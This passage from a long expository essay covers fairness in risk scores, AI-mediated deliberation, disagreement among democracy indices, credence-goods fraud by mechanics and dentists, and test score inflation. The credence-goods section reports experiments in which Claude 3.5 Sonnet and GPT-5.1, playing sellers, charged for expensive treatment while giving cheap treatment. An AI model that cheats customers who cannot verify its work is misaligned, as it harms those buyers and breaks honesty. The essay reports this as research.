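| Base rate | 50% | 32% |
| Average score of those arrested again | 68% | 50% |
| Average score of the others | 32% | 24% |

If a judge detains everyone with a score of 80%, then among people who would not have been arrested again, 10 of 50 in group A (20%) go to jail, compared with 4 of 68 in group B (6%).

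A short calculation explains why no cleverer scoring could avoid the conflict. Let p be a group's base rate, x the average score of those arrested again and y the average score of the others. Calibration makes the group's average score equal to p:

p × x + (1 − p) × y = p

Unless x is 1, this rearranges to:

p/(1 − p) = y/(1 − x)

If both balance conditions hold, x and y are the same in both groups, so p must be the same too. If x is 1, y has to be 0, so the scores predict perfectly.

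The proof applies to a human judge's estimates as much as to a computer's. Adding ten million defendants with the same pattern would not change the percentages. Better information about each defendant could shrink the gaps, and perfect prediction would remove them, but a judge deciding on bail cannot know the future. Unless prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal, somebody has to choose which condition to give up. Data can show how many people each choice would affect, but not whether it is worse to jail more harmless people from one group or to let the same score mean different risks. Kleinberg and colleagues make no recommendation. Even with perfect prediction, people would still disagree about whether it is fair to detain someone for a crime they have not yet committed.

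### Agreement with the help of AI

AI can greatly reduce the work of following Alexandrova's first two rules. A language model could read thousands of wellbeing studies, identify the definition each one relies on, and rerun the analysis with other definitions where the data allow. The third rule requires people to deliberate. Alexandrova proposes bringing together scholars, the researchers who do the measuring, officials and a representative sample of the people affected, but admits that this would be expensive and might not work.

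An experiment with an AI mediator suggests that deliberation could become cheaper. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested a system called the Habermas Machine with 5,734 participants. People in small groups wrote their opinions on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafted many group statements, and another predicted how each person would rank them. The system then held a simulated election and showed the group the winners. People criticized the leading statement, and the system revised it. The process took about 15 minutes per question.

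According to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators in 56% of cases. Disagreement fell in groups with the AI mediator but not in groups without mediation. Tessler and colleagues also replicated the findings with a representative British sample.

The system still needs a rule for combining people's preferences, and choosing that rule raises the same kind of dispute the system is meant to help with. Suppose three people rate one statement 9, 9 and 2 out of 10, and another 6, 6 and 6. The first has the higher average, but the second is better for the least satisfied person. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) describes an earlier version of the system that tried both rules. The Habermas Machine uses rankings instead, and designers could adjust its voting rule to give minorities more weight.

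Participants may not notice such choices. MINT Lab's *Letter in Science (2025)* summarizes a response by Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg, who argue that people may trust the mediator because they misunderstand how much its designers decided. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports a more fundamental objection from Volpe, who doubts that deliberation should aim at consensus. Gallie's account supports that doubt, because it treats rival uses of a concept as a lasting source of useful criticism. An office that adopts one definition of wellbeing could keep publishing figures for the others, so that critics can use them in their arguments.

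A government has a much better reason to use a measure that people agree on than one that an economist prefers. Philosophers disagree about whether agreement also settles what the good is. Some think that certain values are whatever people would agree on under fair conditions, while others think that everyone can agree and be wrong, as many past societies were about what made a good life for a woman. Even on the first view, 15 minutes with a mediator is far from the conditions required.

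Some later systems aim to save even those 15 minutes. *Habermolt* (2026) proposes that people delegate deliberation to AI representatives, because human attention now limits how many can take part. But AI groups may agree too easily. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, gave AI agents the starting answers of people in 100 human groups that had discussed a logic puzzle. In comparisons that corrected for differences in participation or scoring, the AI groups reached full consensus 34 to 44 percentage points more often than the human groups. Their consensus did not indicate whether they were right. Shao could check this because the puzzle has a correct answer, which a dispute about wellbeing lacks.

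People can also agree on words without agreeing on what they mean. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) hypothesizes that ambiguous wording helps groups agree on a policy by postponing their disputes until someone has to apply it. For example, a group might endorse "wellbeing means living a full and free life". To find out how much the members agree, a statistical office could ask each one separately to rank Nora's twenties, forties and sixties by wellbeing.

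## The health of institutions and the disagreement among democracy indices

Democracy, like wellbeing, means different things to different people, yet several organizations publish a score for it every year. In March 2026, the American non-profit Freedom House reported that freedom had declined worldwide in 2025 for the twentieth year in a row. A few weeks later, EIU's *Democracy Index 2025* (2026), from the research arm of The Economist Group, reported that democracy had stabilized that same year after eight years of decline.

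These scores are the most common evidence of whether a country's institutions are healthy, meaning that its courts, parliament, elections and press do their jobs. They describe how the institutions work now, which is weak evidence of how well they would withstand a crisis.

### How the indices work

| Index | What it counts as democracy | Who scores it | How the parts combine |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-Dem, 0 to 1 | Fair elections and the freedoms they need; a second index adds checks on the government and the rule of law | Several outside experts per question, working separately | A statistical model, then a mixture of adding and multiplying |
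| Freedom House, 0 to 100 | Political rights and civil liberties | Analysts, advisers and staff, who reach a consensus | Up to 40 points for political rights plus up to 60 for liberties |
| Polity, −10 to 10 | Open competition for office and limits on the leader's power | A small research team | A weighted sum |
| EIU, 0 to 10 | Elections, working government, participation, political culture and civil liberties | EIU's own analysts | The average of the five |

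V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy) is the largest project. It has involved more than 4,200 scholars and other experts, according to *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026). Its Electoral Democracy Index has five components: the right to vote, elected officials, clean elections, freedom of association and freedom of expression. Its Liberal Democracy Index also covers whether courts and parliaments can restrain the government.

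Two indices can use the same facts about two countries and still rank them differently, because they combine the facts by different rules. Suppose country A scores 0.9 on elections and 0.5 on liberties, while country B scores 0.6 and 0.7. An index that averages the two scores ranks A higher, at 0.70 to 0.65, but an index that uses each country's lower score ranks B higher, at 0.6 to 0.5.

| Rule | Country A | Country B | Leader |
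|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.70 | 0.65 | A |
| 40% elections, 60% liberties | 0.66 | 0.66 | Neither |
| Multiply | 0.45 | 0.42 | A |
| Take the lower score | 0.50 | 0.60 | B |

Averaging lets excellent elections make up for weak liberties. Taking the lower score suits someone who thinks a democracy is only as good as its weakest part. Multiplying falls between the two, since a zero on either part gives zero overall but a high score can still partly offset a low one. Knutsen, Marquardt and colleagues (2024), in *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding*, recommend multiplying when every part is necessary for democracy. V-Dem's electoral index averages the results of adding and multiplying its parts. The 40/60 split matches Freedom House's weights for political rights and civil liberties, and happens to produce a tie here. Learning more about A and B would not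 show which rule is right.

### How V-Dem reconciles its experts

One V-Dem question asks experts whether the media are biased against the opposition, on a scale from 0 (the media cover only the official party) to 4 (they cover all newsworthy parties more or less impartially). Usually five or more experts answer for each country. Little and Meng (2024), in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, report that experts' answers to the same question typically have a standard deviation of 20% to 25% of the scale, or almost one point.

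If V-Dem simply averaged the answers, a country would look worse whenever it happened to get strict experts. Its model instead treats experts like teachers who mark the same essays by different standards. It assumes that each country has a true level on a continuous line, that each expert perceives this level with some error, and that each has personal cut-offs for giving a 1, 2, 3 or 4:

perceived level = true level + error

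answer = how many of the expert's cut-offs the perceived level passes

Suppose a country's true level is 0.5. An expert whose cut-off for a 3 is 0.4 will answer 3, and a stricter one whose cut-off is 0.6 will answer 2, although both perceive the same thing. The model estimates the countries' levels and the experts' cut-offs and reliability together, by finding values that make the whole set of answers likely. If one expert consistently scores lower than the others on the same cases, the model estimates higher cut-offs for that expert. If an expert's scores tend to rise when everyone else's fall, the model gives that expert's answers less weight. The result is a best estimate with a range around it, which is wider when the experts disagree.

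The model cannot correct for a change in standards that all the experts share. The experts give the same answers whether the true level falls by 0.1 or stays the same while all their cut-offs rise by 0.1. The model assumes that cut-offs stay fixed over time, so it would estimate a decline in both cases. Knutsen and colleagues, who include leaders of V-Dem, accept that the model probably could not adjust if all of a country's experts became stricter together.

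### Little and Meng's argument

Backsliding is the gradual loss of democratic qualities. Little and Meng doubted that there was good evidence of it on a global scale. Their argument has four premises:

1. If leaders around the world were successfully undermining democracy, they would lose fewer elections and escape more of the formal limits on their power.
2. Countable indicators show no such change.
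3. Scores that rely on experts' judgment have nevertheless declined.
4. Growing pessimism among the experts probably explains at least part of the difference.

They concluded that existing evidence did not justify claims of a major global decline in democracy, but they did not claim to have ruled one out. They accepted that democracy had declined in Hungary and Venezuela.

By their counts, ruling parties lost about a third of elections in the 2000s, and the rate has been fairly steady since the late 1990s. An index of whether voters have a real choice of parties rose from about 0.7 to 0.95 in the 1990s and then stayed there. Between 2000 and 2018, leaders reached their term limits 234 times. They tried to evade the limit in 60 of these cases and succeeded in 34, with no clear trend. The evidence on the press was mixed, because governments had jailed more journalists since about 2000 but murders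 of journalists had fallen since about 2008.

Little and Meng point out in *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding*, their reply to critics, that none of the critics disputed the finding that electoral competition had held steady. The disagreement is mostly about what the finding means.

### What the counts miss

Ruling parties can keep losing at the same rate even as elections become less fair. Suppose they used to lose a third of fair elections. If they then governed so badly that they would have lost half, but tilted the elections enough to lose only a third, the rate would not change. Little and Meng raise this possibility themselves but know of no evidence for it. They ask why, if leaders have weakened people's rights, they are not staying in power longer. One answer they suggest is that attempts to weaken rights backfire because voters punish the leaders who make them.

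Knutsen and colleagues object that the counts detect only crude abuses, while today's leaders more often weaken courts, the press and civil society step by step. One indicator rates competition for parliament on seven levels, but the lowest five all describe parliaments in which opposition parties hold no seats. A government can therefore do a lot of damage before its score falls. Rulers also know what observers count. One test for election fraud checks the digits of reported results for suspicious patterns, and officials who have heard of it can make up more convincing numbers.

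Even a count of murdered journalists can mislead as a measure of press freedom, because a government that has closed the independent newspapers has fewer journalists left to threaten. The Committee to Protect Journalists, whose figures Little and Meng used, recorded 31 killings in Russia before 2010 and six in the following decade or so, during which press freedom collapsed.

The counts also have gaps. In 43% of country-years, at least a quarter of the indicators in Little and Meng's summary index are missing. The counts also require some judgment. In a leading dataset on elections, two coders agreed on between 58% and 98% of cases, depending on the question. Even when coders agree, the measure may not be valid. Knutsen and colleagues give the example of a rule that calls a country democratic if its name contains the word. Everyone could apply this rule identically, but it would count North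 Korea as a democracy.

Weitzel, Gerring and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Backsliding with Observables*, tried to combine the two approaches by using observable facts to predict the scores of three existing indices. They found that backsliding began later and was weaker than some of the original indices suggested, with at most a modest decline in the average level of democracy. This supports Little and Meng on the size of the decline, though predictions from observable facts also miss abuses that leave those facts unchanged.

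### Whether the experts are too pessimistic

Little and Meng suggested that alarming news coverage, especially about the United States, could make experts rate countries more harshly. If this bias affected everyone equally, scores should have fallen almost everywhere. Knutsen and colleagues found that between 2012 and 2022, V-Dem's electoral score clearly fell in 32 countries and clearly rose in 11, while more than 100 showed no clear change. Scores for free expression fell much more often than scores for elections. Experts can revise their old ratings, but fewer than 1.4% had done so since 2019, and their revisions were not systematically more pessimistic.

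Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues (2025), in *Global Trends and Expert Perceptions*, tested whether gloom about democracy worldwide affects experts' judgments of individual countries. In an experiment with 334 V-Dem experts, they asked roughly half about world democracy first and the rest about their own country first. Such an effect should have made the first group gloomier about their own countries.

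Most of the experts (88%) thought that world democracy had declined. Those who had just been asked about the world rated their own country's trend at 0.31 on a scale from 0 (a substantial decline) to 1 (a substantial increase), while the others rated it at 0.35. This difference of 0.04 was not statistically significant. The same question order lowered ratings of the country's restaurants by 0.08, which was significant. Marquardt and colleagues take this as a sign that experts can keep general pessimism out of judgments about their own subject.

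The experiment does not quite show that. The confidence interval for democracy runs from a fall of 0.11 to a rise of 0.02, so the effect may have been as large as it was for restaurants. One extra question also adds little to the years of bad news both groups had already read.

Marquardt and colleagues also estimated how experts' views of world democracy related to their actual V-Dem ratings. The typical indicator of liberal democracy would fall by 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1 if experts were as pessimistic as the real ones, and rise by 0.04 if they were equally optimistic. This difference is small for a single country, but the world average of V-Dem's liberal index has fallen by only about 0.04 since 2012. The comparison is rough, because one figure is for single indicators and the other is for an index. The relationship may also run the other way, if experts are pessimistic about the world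 because of what they have seen at home.

Pessimism is therefore a poor explanation for large declines in particular countries, but it could still account for part of a small decline in the world average.

### The ratings for 2025

All the main indices show that democracy in the United States declined in 2025, but they differ on how much. Pew Research Center published three of the series side by side, and V-Dem gives the electoral scores.

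| Index | 2024 | 2025 | Fall as a share of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-Dem, liberal | 0.75 | 0.57 | 18% |
| V-Dem, electoral | 0.84 | 0.74 | 10% |
| Freedom House | 84 | 81 | 3% |
| EIU | 7.85 | 7.65 | 2% |

V-Dem estimates that these were the largest one-year falls in American history since 1789, and they left the United States 51st of 179 countries on the liberal index. Nord and colleagues report that it lost its status as a liberal democracy for the first time in over 50 years. Freedom House still rates it Free, but L'Orient Today's *US earns its lowest ever score on freedom index* (2026) notes that its score of 81 is the lowest since the 100-point system began in 2002. The EIU lowered its rank from 28th to 34th and credits the courts with limiting the damage.

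Polity had reacted much earlier. It lowered the American score from 10 to 8 after the 2016 election and to 5 in 2020, the same as Somalia's. Little and Meng found this implausible, since even the 8 was lower than the country's score before women could vote. This is partly because Polity does not measure how many people have the right to vote. According to *American Democracy Reaches 50-Year Low* (2026), Polity described the United States in October 2025 as "no longer a democracy".

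The indices differ more on the world as a whole. Nord and colleagues count 44 countries moving towards autocracy and 18 moving towards democracy. EIU's world average rose slightly, from 5.17 to 5.19 according to The Common Sense's *Global Democracy Slide Pauses in 2025*, and almost three quarters of countries held steady or improved. EIU suggests that media attention to the United States has made the decline seem universal, which is close to Little and Meng's suspicion about experts. V-Dem itself describes most countries as about as democratic in 2025 as in 2015, which is less alarming than the headlines.

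How much a global democracy score changes depends on whether it's averaged across countries or across people. Suppose one of ten countries has half the world's population, and its score falls by 0.3 while the others stay the same. The average across countries falls by 0.03, but the average across people falls by 0.15. On V-Dem's liberal democracy index, the average across countries is back to its 1995 level and the average across people to its 1978 level.

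The disagreement among indices also depends on where each sets its thresholds. eNCA's *US earns its lowest-ever score on freedom index* reports that 21% of people live in countries that Freedom House rates Free, whereas Nord and colleagues put 7% in liberal democracies. The United States, with about 4% of the world's population, accounts for more than a quarter of that gap.

### Errors, missing facts and different ideas of democracy

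A review of more than 100 papers, *Towards a unified approach to research on democratic backsliding*, attributes the disagreement in this field to inattention to measurement and to the concept of democracy. The American scores help to separate these two causes. V-Dem's liberal score fell by 0.18 and its electoral score by 0.10 in the same year. The liberal index includes the electoral one, so the extra fall came from what it adds, mainly checks on the government and the rule of law. Someone who thinks democracy consists of competitive elections can accept every expert's answer and still see a much smaller decline. The choice between 1978 and 1995 is also a value judgment, since both dates rest on the same country scores.

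Coder error explains less of the American case. V-Dem's range for the 2025 liberal score is 0.51 to 0.62, and even 0.62 is far below 0.75. But this is a 68% interval, so the true value could well lie outside it, and it doesn't account for any bias that all the experts share.

Missing information also causes some disagreement. A minister may telephone an editor to kill a story without anyone else knowing, so one expert infers pressure and another does not. Other information is only late. V-Dem rates the conduct of elections only in election years, so the American election items for 2025 still describe the 2024 vote.

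Complete records would settle factual questions, such as what a minister said or how votes were counted. People could still disagree about whether a country with excellent elections and weak courts is more democratic than one with weak elections and excellent courts, because democracy is an essentially contested concept.

### What AI coding can reduce

Two tests have compared language models with V-Dem's experts. Weidmann, Faulborn and García (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Democracy Coders with Attitudes*, gave GPT-4o and Llama-3.1 the wording of 54 V-Dem questions and asked for scores for 171 countries in 2023. The models received no documents, so they relied on their training. The average correlation with the experts' scores was 0.64 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for Llama-3.1.

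The models also differed from the experts in opposite directions. GPT-4o scored about 80% of countries lower than the experts did, and Llama scored 97% of them higher. Both models' scores were close to the experts' for easy countries such as Denmark, but diverged where the experts disagreed with each other, which is where help would be most useful. Averaging the two models' scores removed most of the gap, but only because their differences happened to offset each other, and nobody knows in advance whether a new model will score countries lower or higher than the experts do.

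In *JEV versus LLMs*, Denney and DiGiuseppe (2026) repeated the test on 53 of the questions with newer models. JEV, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers instead of writing text, reached 0.68. GPT-6 Luna reached 0.63 and the open model Qwen3.8-27B reached 0.59. The gain over GPT-4o was small, even though the newer models could have seen the published 2023 scores in training. These models are inexpensive, and stronger ones may do better.

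All the models did worse on scores that had changed since the previous year. This matters a great deal for studying backsliding, because a model can agree with the experts on most countries by reproducing those countries' reputations. Agreement with experts is also the wrong test for pessimism that the experts share, because a model that had learned the same pessimism from the same newspapers would agree with them.

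AI looks more promising when it is given text to analyze. Denney and DiGiuseppe also had models place British party manifestos on an economic scale, sentence by sentence, and the results correlated at about 0.97 with expert coding. News articles were harder to classify. Of 322 BBC articles, 53 concerned conflict, and Qwen identified only six of them when given only the category names. ConfliBERT, a model specialized in conflict, did much better.

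The best use of such tools is probably to build the counts that Little and Meng wanted but did not have. A model could read court records, broadcasting licences and local news in every language, and list each prosecution of a journalist or dismissal of a judge. The Democratic Erosion Consortium's *A Guide to Measuring Democratic Erosion* (2025) warns that event data show how erosion happens but are hard to combine into comparisons between countries. More reporting can also raise the count even if abuse has not increased. A researcher would have to estimate how many events went unrecorded in 1995, when few people carried a camera, and how many go unrecorded now where the government has closed the newspapers.

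AI could also help detect changing standards, which V-Dem's model cannot do. A researcher could take descriptions of court cases and press laws from 1995 and 2025, remove the names and dates, shuffle them, and have one unchanged model rate them all with the same instructions. If the 2025 cases were still rated worse, stricter standards could not explain the difference, provided the two sets were equally complete and the model could not guess the year. Human experts could rate a sample of the same shuffled cases to show whether they are harsher when they know a case is recent.

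## Credence goods: quality the buyer cannot check

People who read a democracy score have to trust the experts who produced it, because few readers could check the courts of 179 countries themselves. Car owners depend on a mechanic in much the same way when he tells them they need a new part. They pay, the car runs again, and they never learn whether a ten-minute adjustment would have been enough.

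*Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) introduced the term "credence good" for such purchases, adding it to an earlier classification of goods. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) illustrates the older categories with petrol, clothes and wine. Petrol is an ordinary good, because buyers already know what it is like. Clothes are a search good, which buyers can judge by inspecting them before they pay. Wine is an experience good, which buyers can judge only by drinking it. Buyers may be unable to judge a credence good even after using it.

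When delay, diffuseness, counterfactuality or contestedness makes a good hard to measure, usually nobody knows its quality at the time of the decision. With a credence good, the seller often knows and may profit from hiding it. The difficulty is therefore largely practical, since a full record of a mechanic's inspection would show what was wrong with the car. Medicine is less clear-cut because whether a patient needed an operation depends on how the patient would have fared without it, which even an honest surgeon can only estimate.

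### Three ways to cheat a customer

*On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) sets out the standard model of these markets. The seller posts prices for a small repair and a large one. The customer, who knows only that something is wrong, decides whether to come in. The seller then finds the fault, chooses a repair and writes the bill. A large repair fixes any fault, while a small one fixes only a small fault.

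Suppose a garage charges $200 for a small repair that costs it $100, and $600 for a large repair that costs it $400. Half the cars that come in have a small fault and half have a large one.

| What the garage does | Its profit | If the fault was small | If the fault was large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small repair, small bill | $100 | Honest | Undertreatment |
| Small repair, large bill | $500 | Overcharging | Undertreatment and overcharging |
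| Large repair, large bill | $200 | Overtreatment | Honest |

Car owners notice undertreatment because the car still doesn't run. After overcharging or overtreatment, the car works as well as it would after an honest repair, so they see no reason to complain.

A liability rule, under which the garage gets no money unless the car works, prevents undertreatment. The garage can still do a small repair and charge for a large one. Customers who foresee this will treat $600 as the price of every repair and look for a garage whose highest price is lower. Competition then pushes garages towards a single price for all repairs, which in this example is the average cost of $250. With only one price, a garage cannot overcharge in this way, and it has no reason to do an unnecessary large repair, which would cost it another $300.

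Overcharging also disappears if customers can verify which repair they got, for example because the garage hands over the old parts. But the garage earns $200 on a large repair and $100 on a small one, so it will give everyone a large repair. If it cut the price of a large repair to $450, it would earn only $50 on each and would give everyone a small one. At $500, it earns $100 on either repair and has no reason to lie. Economists call this an equal markup, and it removes both overtreatment and undertreatment. It works only if customers can verify the repair. Otherwise the garage can do a small repair, charge $500 and earn $400.

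Without liability or verification, the garage always does the small repair and charges for the large one. Customers who understand this will pay only for a 50% chance of a working car. Competition drives the price down to $100, and half the cars stay broken. If large faults are common enough, the market disappears. Suppose a working car is worth $900 to its owner and nine cars in ten have a large fault. A one-in-ten chance of a working car is worth $90, but the small repair costs $100, so nobody trades, although every large repair would have created $500 of value.

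Dulleck and Kerschbamer prove that prices alone can keep sellers honest if either liability or verification holds, all customers are alike, and customers accept the repair once they have the diagnosis. The proof also assumes that sellers are honest when they gain nothing by lying, and that customers know the seller's costs, which Dulleck and Kerschbamer admit is "a very strong assumption".

*Credence goods in the literature* (Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, 2020), a review of later research, reports that only half of this result held up in the laboratory. When people played the game for money over 16 rounds, liability made the market work much better, but verification hardly helped. A likely reason is that sellers differ in how they feel about customers. Equal markups fail with a seller who is happy to see the customer lose, while liability works whatever the seller's motives. Competition between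 sellers lowered prices, but without liability or verification it also raised undertreatment from 53% to 73%.

Liability is hardest to enforce where it matters most. A failed treatment doesn't prove that the doctor skimped, because some illnesses have no cure. A court also can't check whether a patient is still in pain.

### Testing sellers with a known problem

Researchers who already know the answer to a problem can bring it to sellers and detect fraud that customers can't see. In *Don't get taken for a ride* (Balafoutas 2013), five undercover passengers took 348 taxi rides on 16 routes in Athens. They posed as locals, as Greeks from elsewhere who said they didn't know the city, or as English speakers who said the same. Drivers hardly ever took the locals on detours, and the detours were about twice as long for the other two groups. Drivers overcharged about 22% of the English speakers,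 who presumably didn't know the fare rules either, and about 6% of the Greeks. Most drivers were honest, but those who cheated did so mainly where the passenger was unlikely to notice.

According to The Journalist's Resource, a man in his twenties with a superficial cavity visited 180 dentists in a Swiss experiment. Swiss guidelines say a dentist should check such a cavity again in a year and not fill it, but 50 of the dentists (28%) recommended treatment he didn't need. The experiment can't reveal motives, so some of them may have been cautious rather than greedy. But *Health Services as Credence Goods* (Gottschalk, Mimra and Waibel, 2017) found more unnecessary recommendations from dentists with short waiting times, who had more empty appointments to fill.

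In Austria, researchers took computers with a known fault to repair shops. The average bill was about €70, but it was more than 80% higher when the customer mentioned that insurance would pay. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer report that the shops replaced more parts than necessary and charged for more hours than they worked.

No single passenger, patient or computer owner could have discovered any of this. The experiments measure quality across a whole market, which is enough for a regulator, but a particular patient can't use them to decide whether to have the filling.

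### Reputation, second opinions and separate diagnosis

Reputation gives customers limited protection, because they can't report cheating they haven't noticed. In an American experiment, an undercover driver told some mechanics that she was new in town and looking for a regular garage, and told others that she was leaving town. More than half the repairs were unnecessary, and the prospect of repeat business did not change this. It only lowered the diagnosis fee, which customers can see, by about 37%. Concern for reputation can even discourage honest work. A mechanic who has just replaced two engines may hesitate to replace a third that needs it, for fear of looking like someone who always replaces engines. However, online ratings did improve outcomes in a field experiment on computer repairs.

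Second opinions have worked better in the laboratory than in the field. In one laboratory experiment, overtreatment fell when people could consult another seller, but the market as a whole did better only if the second visit was cheap. The Swiss patient told some dentists that he had posted his X-ray on a website where other dentists give free advice. Those he told recommended unnecessary treatment 27% of the time, compared with 29% for the rest, a difference that chance could easily explain.

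Another remedy is to have one expert diagnose the problem and a different one treat it, as when doctors prescribe drugs that only pharmacists may sell. Bester and Dahm's *Credence Goods, Costly Diagnosis, and Subjective Evaluation* (2014) shows that in theory this can always produce the best outcome, even if the diagnosis takes effort that the customer can't see. In a laboratory version, separating the two roles cut overtreatment by 26% but raised undertreatment by 19%, and the overall gain of 5% was not significant. Separation is also wasteful when finding the fault is most of the work, as when a mechanic has already taken a gearbox apart and could repair it with little extra effort.

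### When the government pays for someone else

Governments buy schooling, care and policing for people who pay for them only through taxes, if at all. The official who pays a care home's invoice doesn't see the care it covers. The residents experience that care, but they don't know what was billed and may not know what better care would look like. A resident with dementia may be unable to complain.

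Taxi drivers, like the Austrian repair shops, may charge more when someone else is paying. In a later experiment in Athens, reported in *Second-Degree Moral Hazard in a Real-World Credence Goods Market*, Balafoutas, Kerschbamer and Sutter had some passengers mention that their employer would reimburse the fare. Drivers overcharged 37% of these passengers, compared with 20% of the others. The drivers seem to have expected passengers who would be reimbursed to care less about the cost.

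Governments can pay providers for each service or a fixed amount per person, and each method invites a different kind of cheating. In a laboratory experiment, medical students playing doctors tended to overtreat patients when paid per service and undertreat them when paid a fixed sum per patient. Schools face similar incentives because they often both decide what help a child needs and provide it. A school that gets extra money for every pupil with a reading difficulty has a reason to find more such pupils, while a school that gets the same amount for every child has a reason to overlook them.

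A liability rule would have to define success. A test score can define it for schools, but only for the skills on the test. A city could withhold money from its police when crime rises, but a recession may have caused the rise. The police chief who advises the council on how many officers it needs also runs the force, and when a street stays quiet, the council can't tell whether the street needed the patrols. The chief, who is the seller here, may not know either, so closer questioning might not help.

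But unlike an individual patient, a government can send the same case to many providers, as the Swiss researchers did. If 50 care assessors receive the same file and recommend anywhere from two to 20 hours of help a week, many of them must be wrong, even if nobody knows the right number. Voters have a weaker version of this check on the government itself. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer describe a model in which politicians know more than voters about how much public spending is necessary, and the opposition acts as a second opinion.

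### AI as adviser and as seller

AI makes second opinions very cheap, and in laboratory experiments they worked best when they were very cheap. A patient can show an AI the dentist's X-ray and ask whether the guidelines support a filling. This helps most when the buyer can pass on the evidence the seller used. It helps less when a car owner can only describe the noise a gearbox makes, because the AI can't inspect the gearbox.

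Customers can also lose money by telling the seller what they think is wrong. In a German experiment, computer owners who offered a correct guess about the fault paid the same as those who said nothing, but those who offered a wrong guess paid twice as much. Someone who repeats an AI's mistaken diagnosis to the shop may therefore do worse than someone who never asked the AI. It is probably safer to get the shop's diagnosis first and have the AI check it.

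An AI can sell advice that the buyer can't check. In *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, Erlei (2025) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, play the seller in a game much like the garage example. When Erlei instructed it to earn as much as possible and imposed no rules, it always provided the cheap treatment and charged for the expensive one, even when told that its choices affected real people's pay. About 30% of human sellers planned to cheat at least one customer. Among human buyers, 44% were willing to deal with the AI, compared with 66% for human sellers. Under a liability rule, the share was 78% for both.

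In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) used GPT-5.1 for both sellers and buyers. Even with no stated goal and no rules, the sellers planned to cheat. Over 16 rounds, the buyers started to buy as prices fell, although the cheating continued. They responded to prices and ignored the markups, which would have shown what the sellers stood to gain. In one version, with profit-seeking sellers whom the buyers could recognize from round to round, each group of four buyers earned $55 in total, compared with the $102 they would have earned by never buying.

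These results don't show that a chatbot will cheat a patient, because the models were playing an abstract game between "Player A" and "Player B", with instructions to find a strategy, and newer models may behave differently. The AI sellers rarely cheated when Erlei and Meub instructed them to maximize both sides' total earnings. The more worrying implication is that a company can make its AI honest or dishonest with one sentence that customers never see.

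That sentence could also be an advantage, because a company can publish its AI's instructions, unlike a dentist's motives. Erlei let human sellers hand their decisions to an AI and choose its goal. When buyers could see the goal, these markets did better than all-human ones, because buyers avoided the selfish sellers. The gain disappeared when the goal was hidden. Outside the laboratory, buyers can't tell whether the published instructions are the real ones, so an inspector would have to check. The inspector could also give the AI the Swiss dental case thousands of times, varying the patient's apparent wealth, at far lower cost than sending a man to 180 dentists. As with dentists, this works only if the AI can't tell the test from a real patient.

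### When a second AI adds information

Suppose half of patients need an operation, and an AI is wrong about one in five of those who need it and one in five of those who don't. If it recommends the operation, there is an 80% chance that the patient needs it. The value of asking a second, equally accurate AI depends on how often it repeats the first one's answer.

| How often the second AI repeats the first | Both wrong | They disagree | Chance the operation is needed if both recommend it |
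|---|---|---|---|
| Never (independent errors) | 4% | 32% | 94% |
| In half of cases | 12% | 16% | 86% |
| Always | 20% | 0% | 80% |

A second AI can repeat the first one's answer without seeing it. Two systems trained on the same textbooks may share the same misconception, and two copies of one model are likely to share most of their misconceptions. It helps if the second AI has different training or different evidence. It can catch an error in the first scan if it examines a new scan, but not if it reads only the first AI's summary. If a clinic pays for both systems, both may also lean towards recommending surgery, however differently their makers trained them.

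The form of the question also matters. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer describe a model by Pesendorfer and Wolinsky in which experts may guess instead of making the effort to diagnose. A customer who waits for two matching recommendations is protected from guesses, because there are so many possible treatments that two guesses would never match. But if the customer asks only whether a quote is fair, two random guesses will match half the time. It is therefore better to ask each AI to name the fault without showing it the garage's answer, though two similar AIs may still tend to make the same guess.

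Anyone can measure how independent two AIs are by testing them on cases whose answers are known. If each is wrong in 20% of cases and their errors are independent, both would be wrong in about 4%. If both are wrong in 12%, a patient should put much less trust in their agreement. Hospitals can assemble such cases from patients whose diagnosis later became certain. This would be much harder for schooling, because the assessors would first have to agree on what each child should have received.

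## Understanding and the inflation of test scores

Assessors may disagree about what teaching a child should have received, but a school can test what the child has learned. A test score is a proxy for understanding, which here means the ability to use knowledge in unfamiliar cases. A pupil who understands area can work out how much paint a wall with a window needs, even if all the textbook exercises were about gardens.

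As Campbell's law predicts, test scores become a worse guide to students' understanding once jobs, bonuses or a school's survival depend on them. *Test-Based Accountability in K–12 Education* (Ho and Polikoff, 2025) therefore argues that test designers should plan for such uses from the start, because a test shown to be valid under low stakes may not stay valid under high ones.

### A test is a sample

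A test can cover only a small part of a subject. In *Learning From Research on Test Based Accountability*, the Harvard education researcher Daniel Koretz compares it to an opinion poll. Before Colombia's 2010 presidential election, pollsters questioned 2,000 people. The pollsters cared about those people's votes only as a sign of how everyone else would vote. If a candidate had bought each of the 2,000 a car, the poll would have stopped predicting the election, even if they all answered truthfully.

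Suppose a subject consists of 400 skills, and the yearly test covers 40 of them. A class knows 200 of the 400, including 20 of the 40 on the test, and its teacher has time to teach 20 more.

| What the teacher does | Share of the subject known | Score if the same 40 skills return | Average score if the test draws 40 at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teaches nothing new | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Teaches 20 skills from across the subject | 55% | 55% | 55% |
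| Teaches the 20 missing skills on the test | 55% | 100% | 55% |
| Does the same, while pupils forget 20 untested skills | 50% | 100% | 50% |

Drilling the tested skills raises the score by 50 percentage points and knowledge of the subject by at most five.

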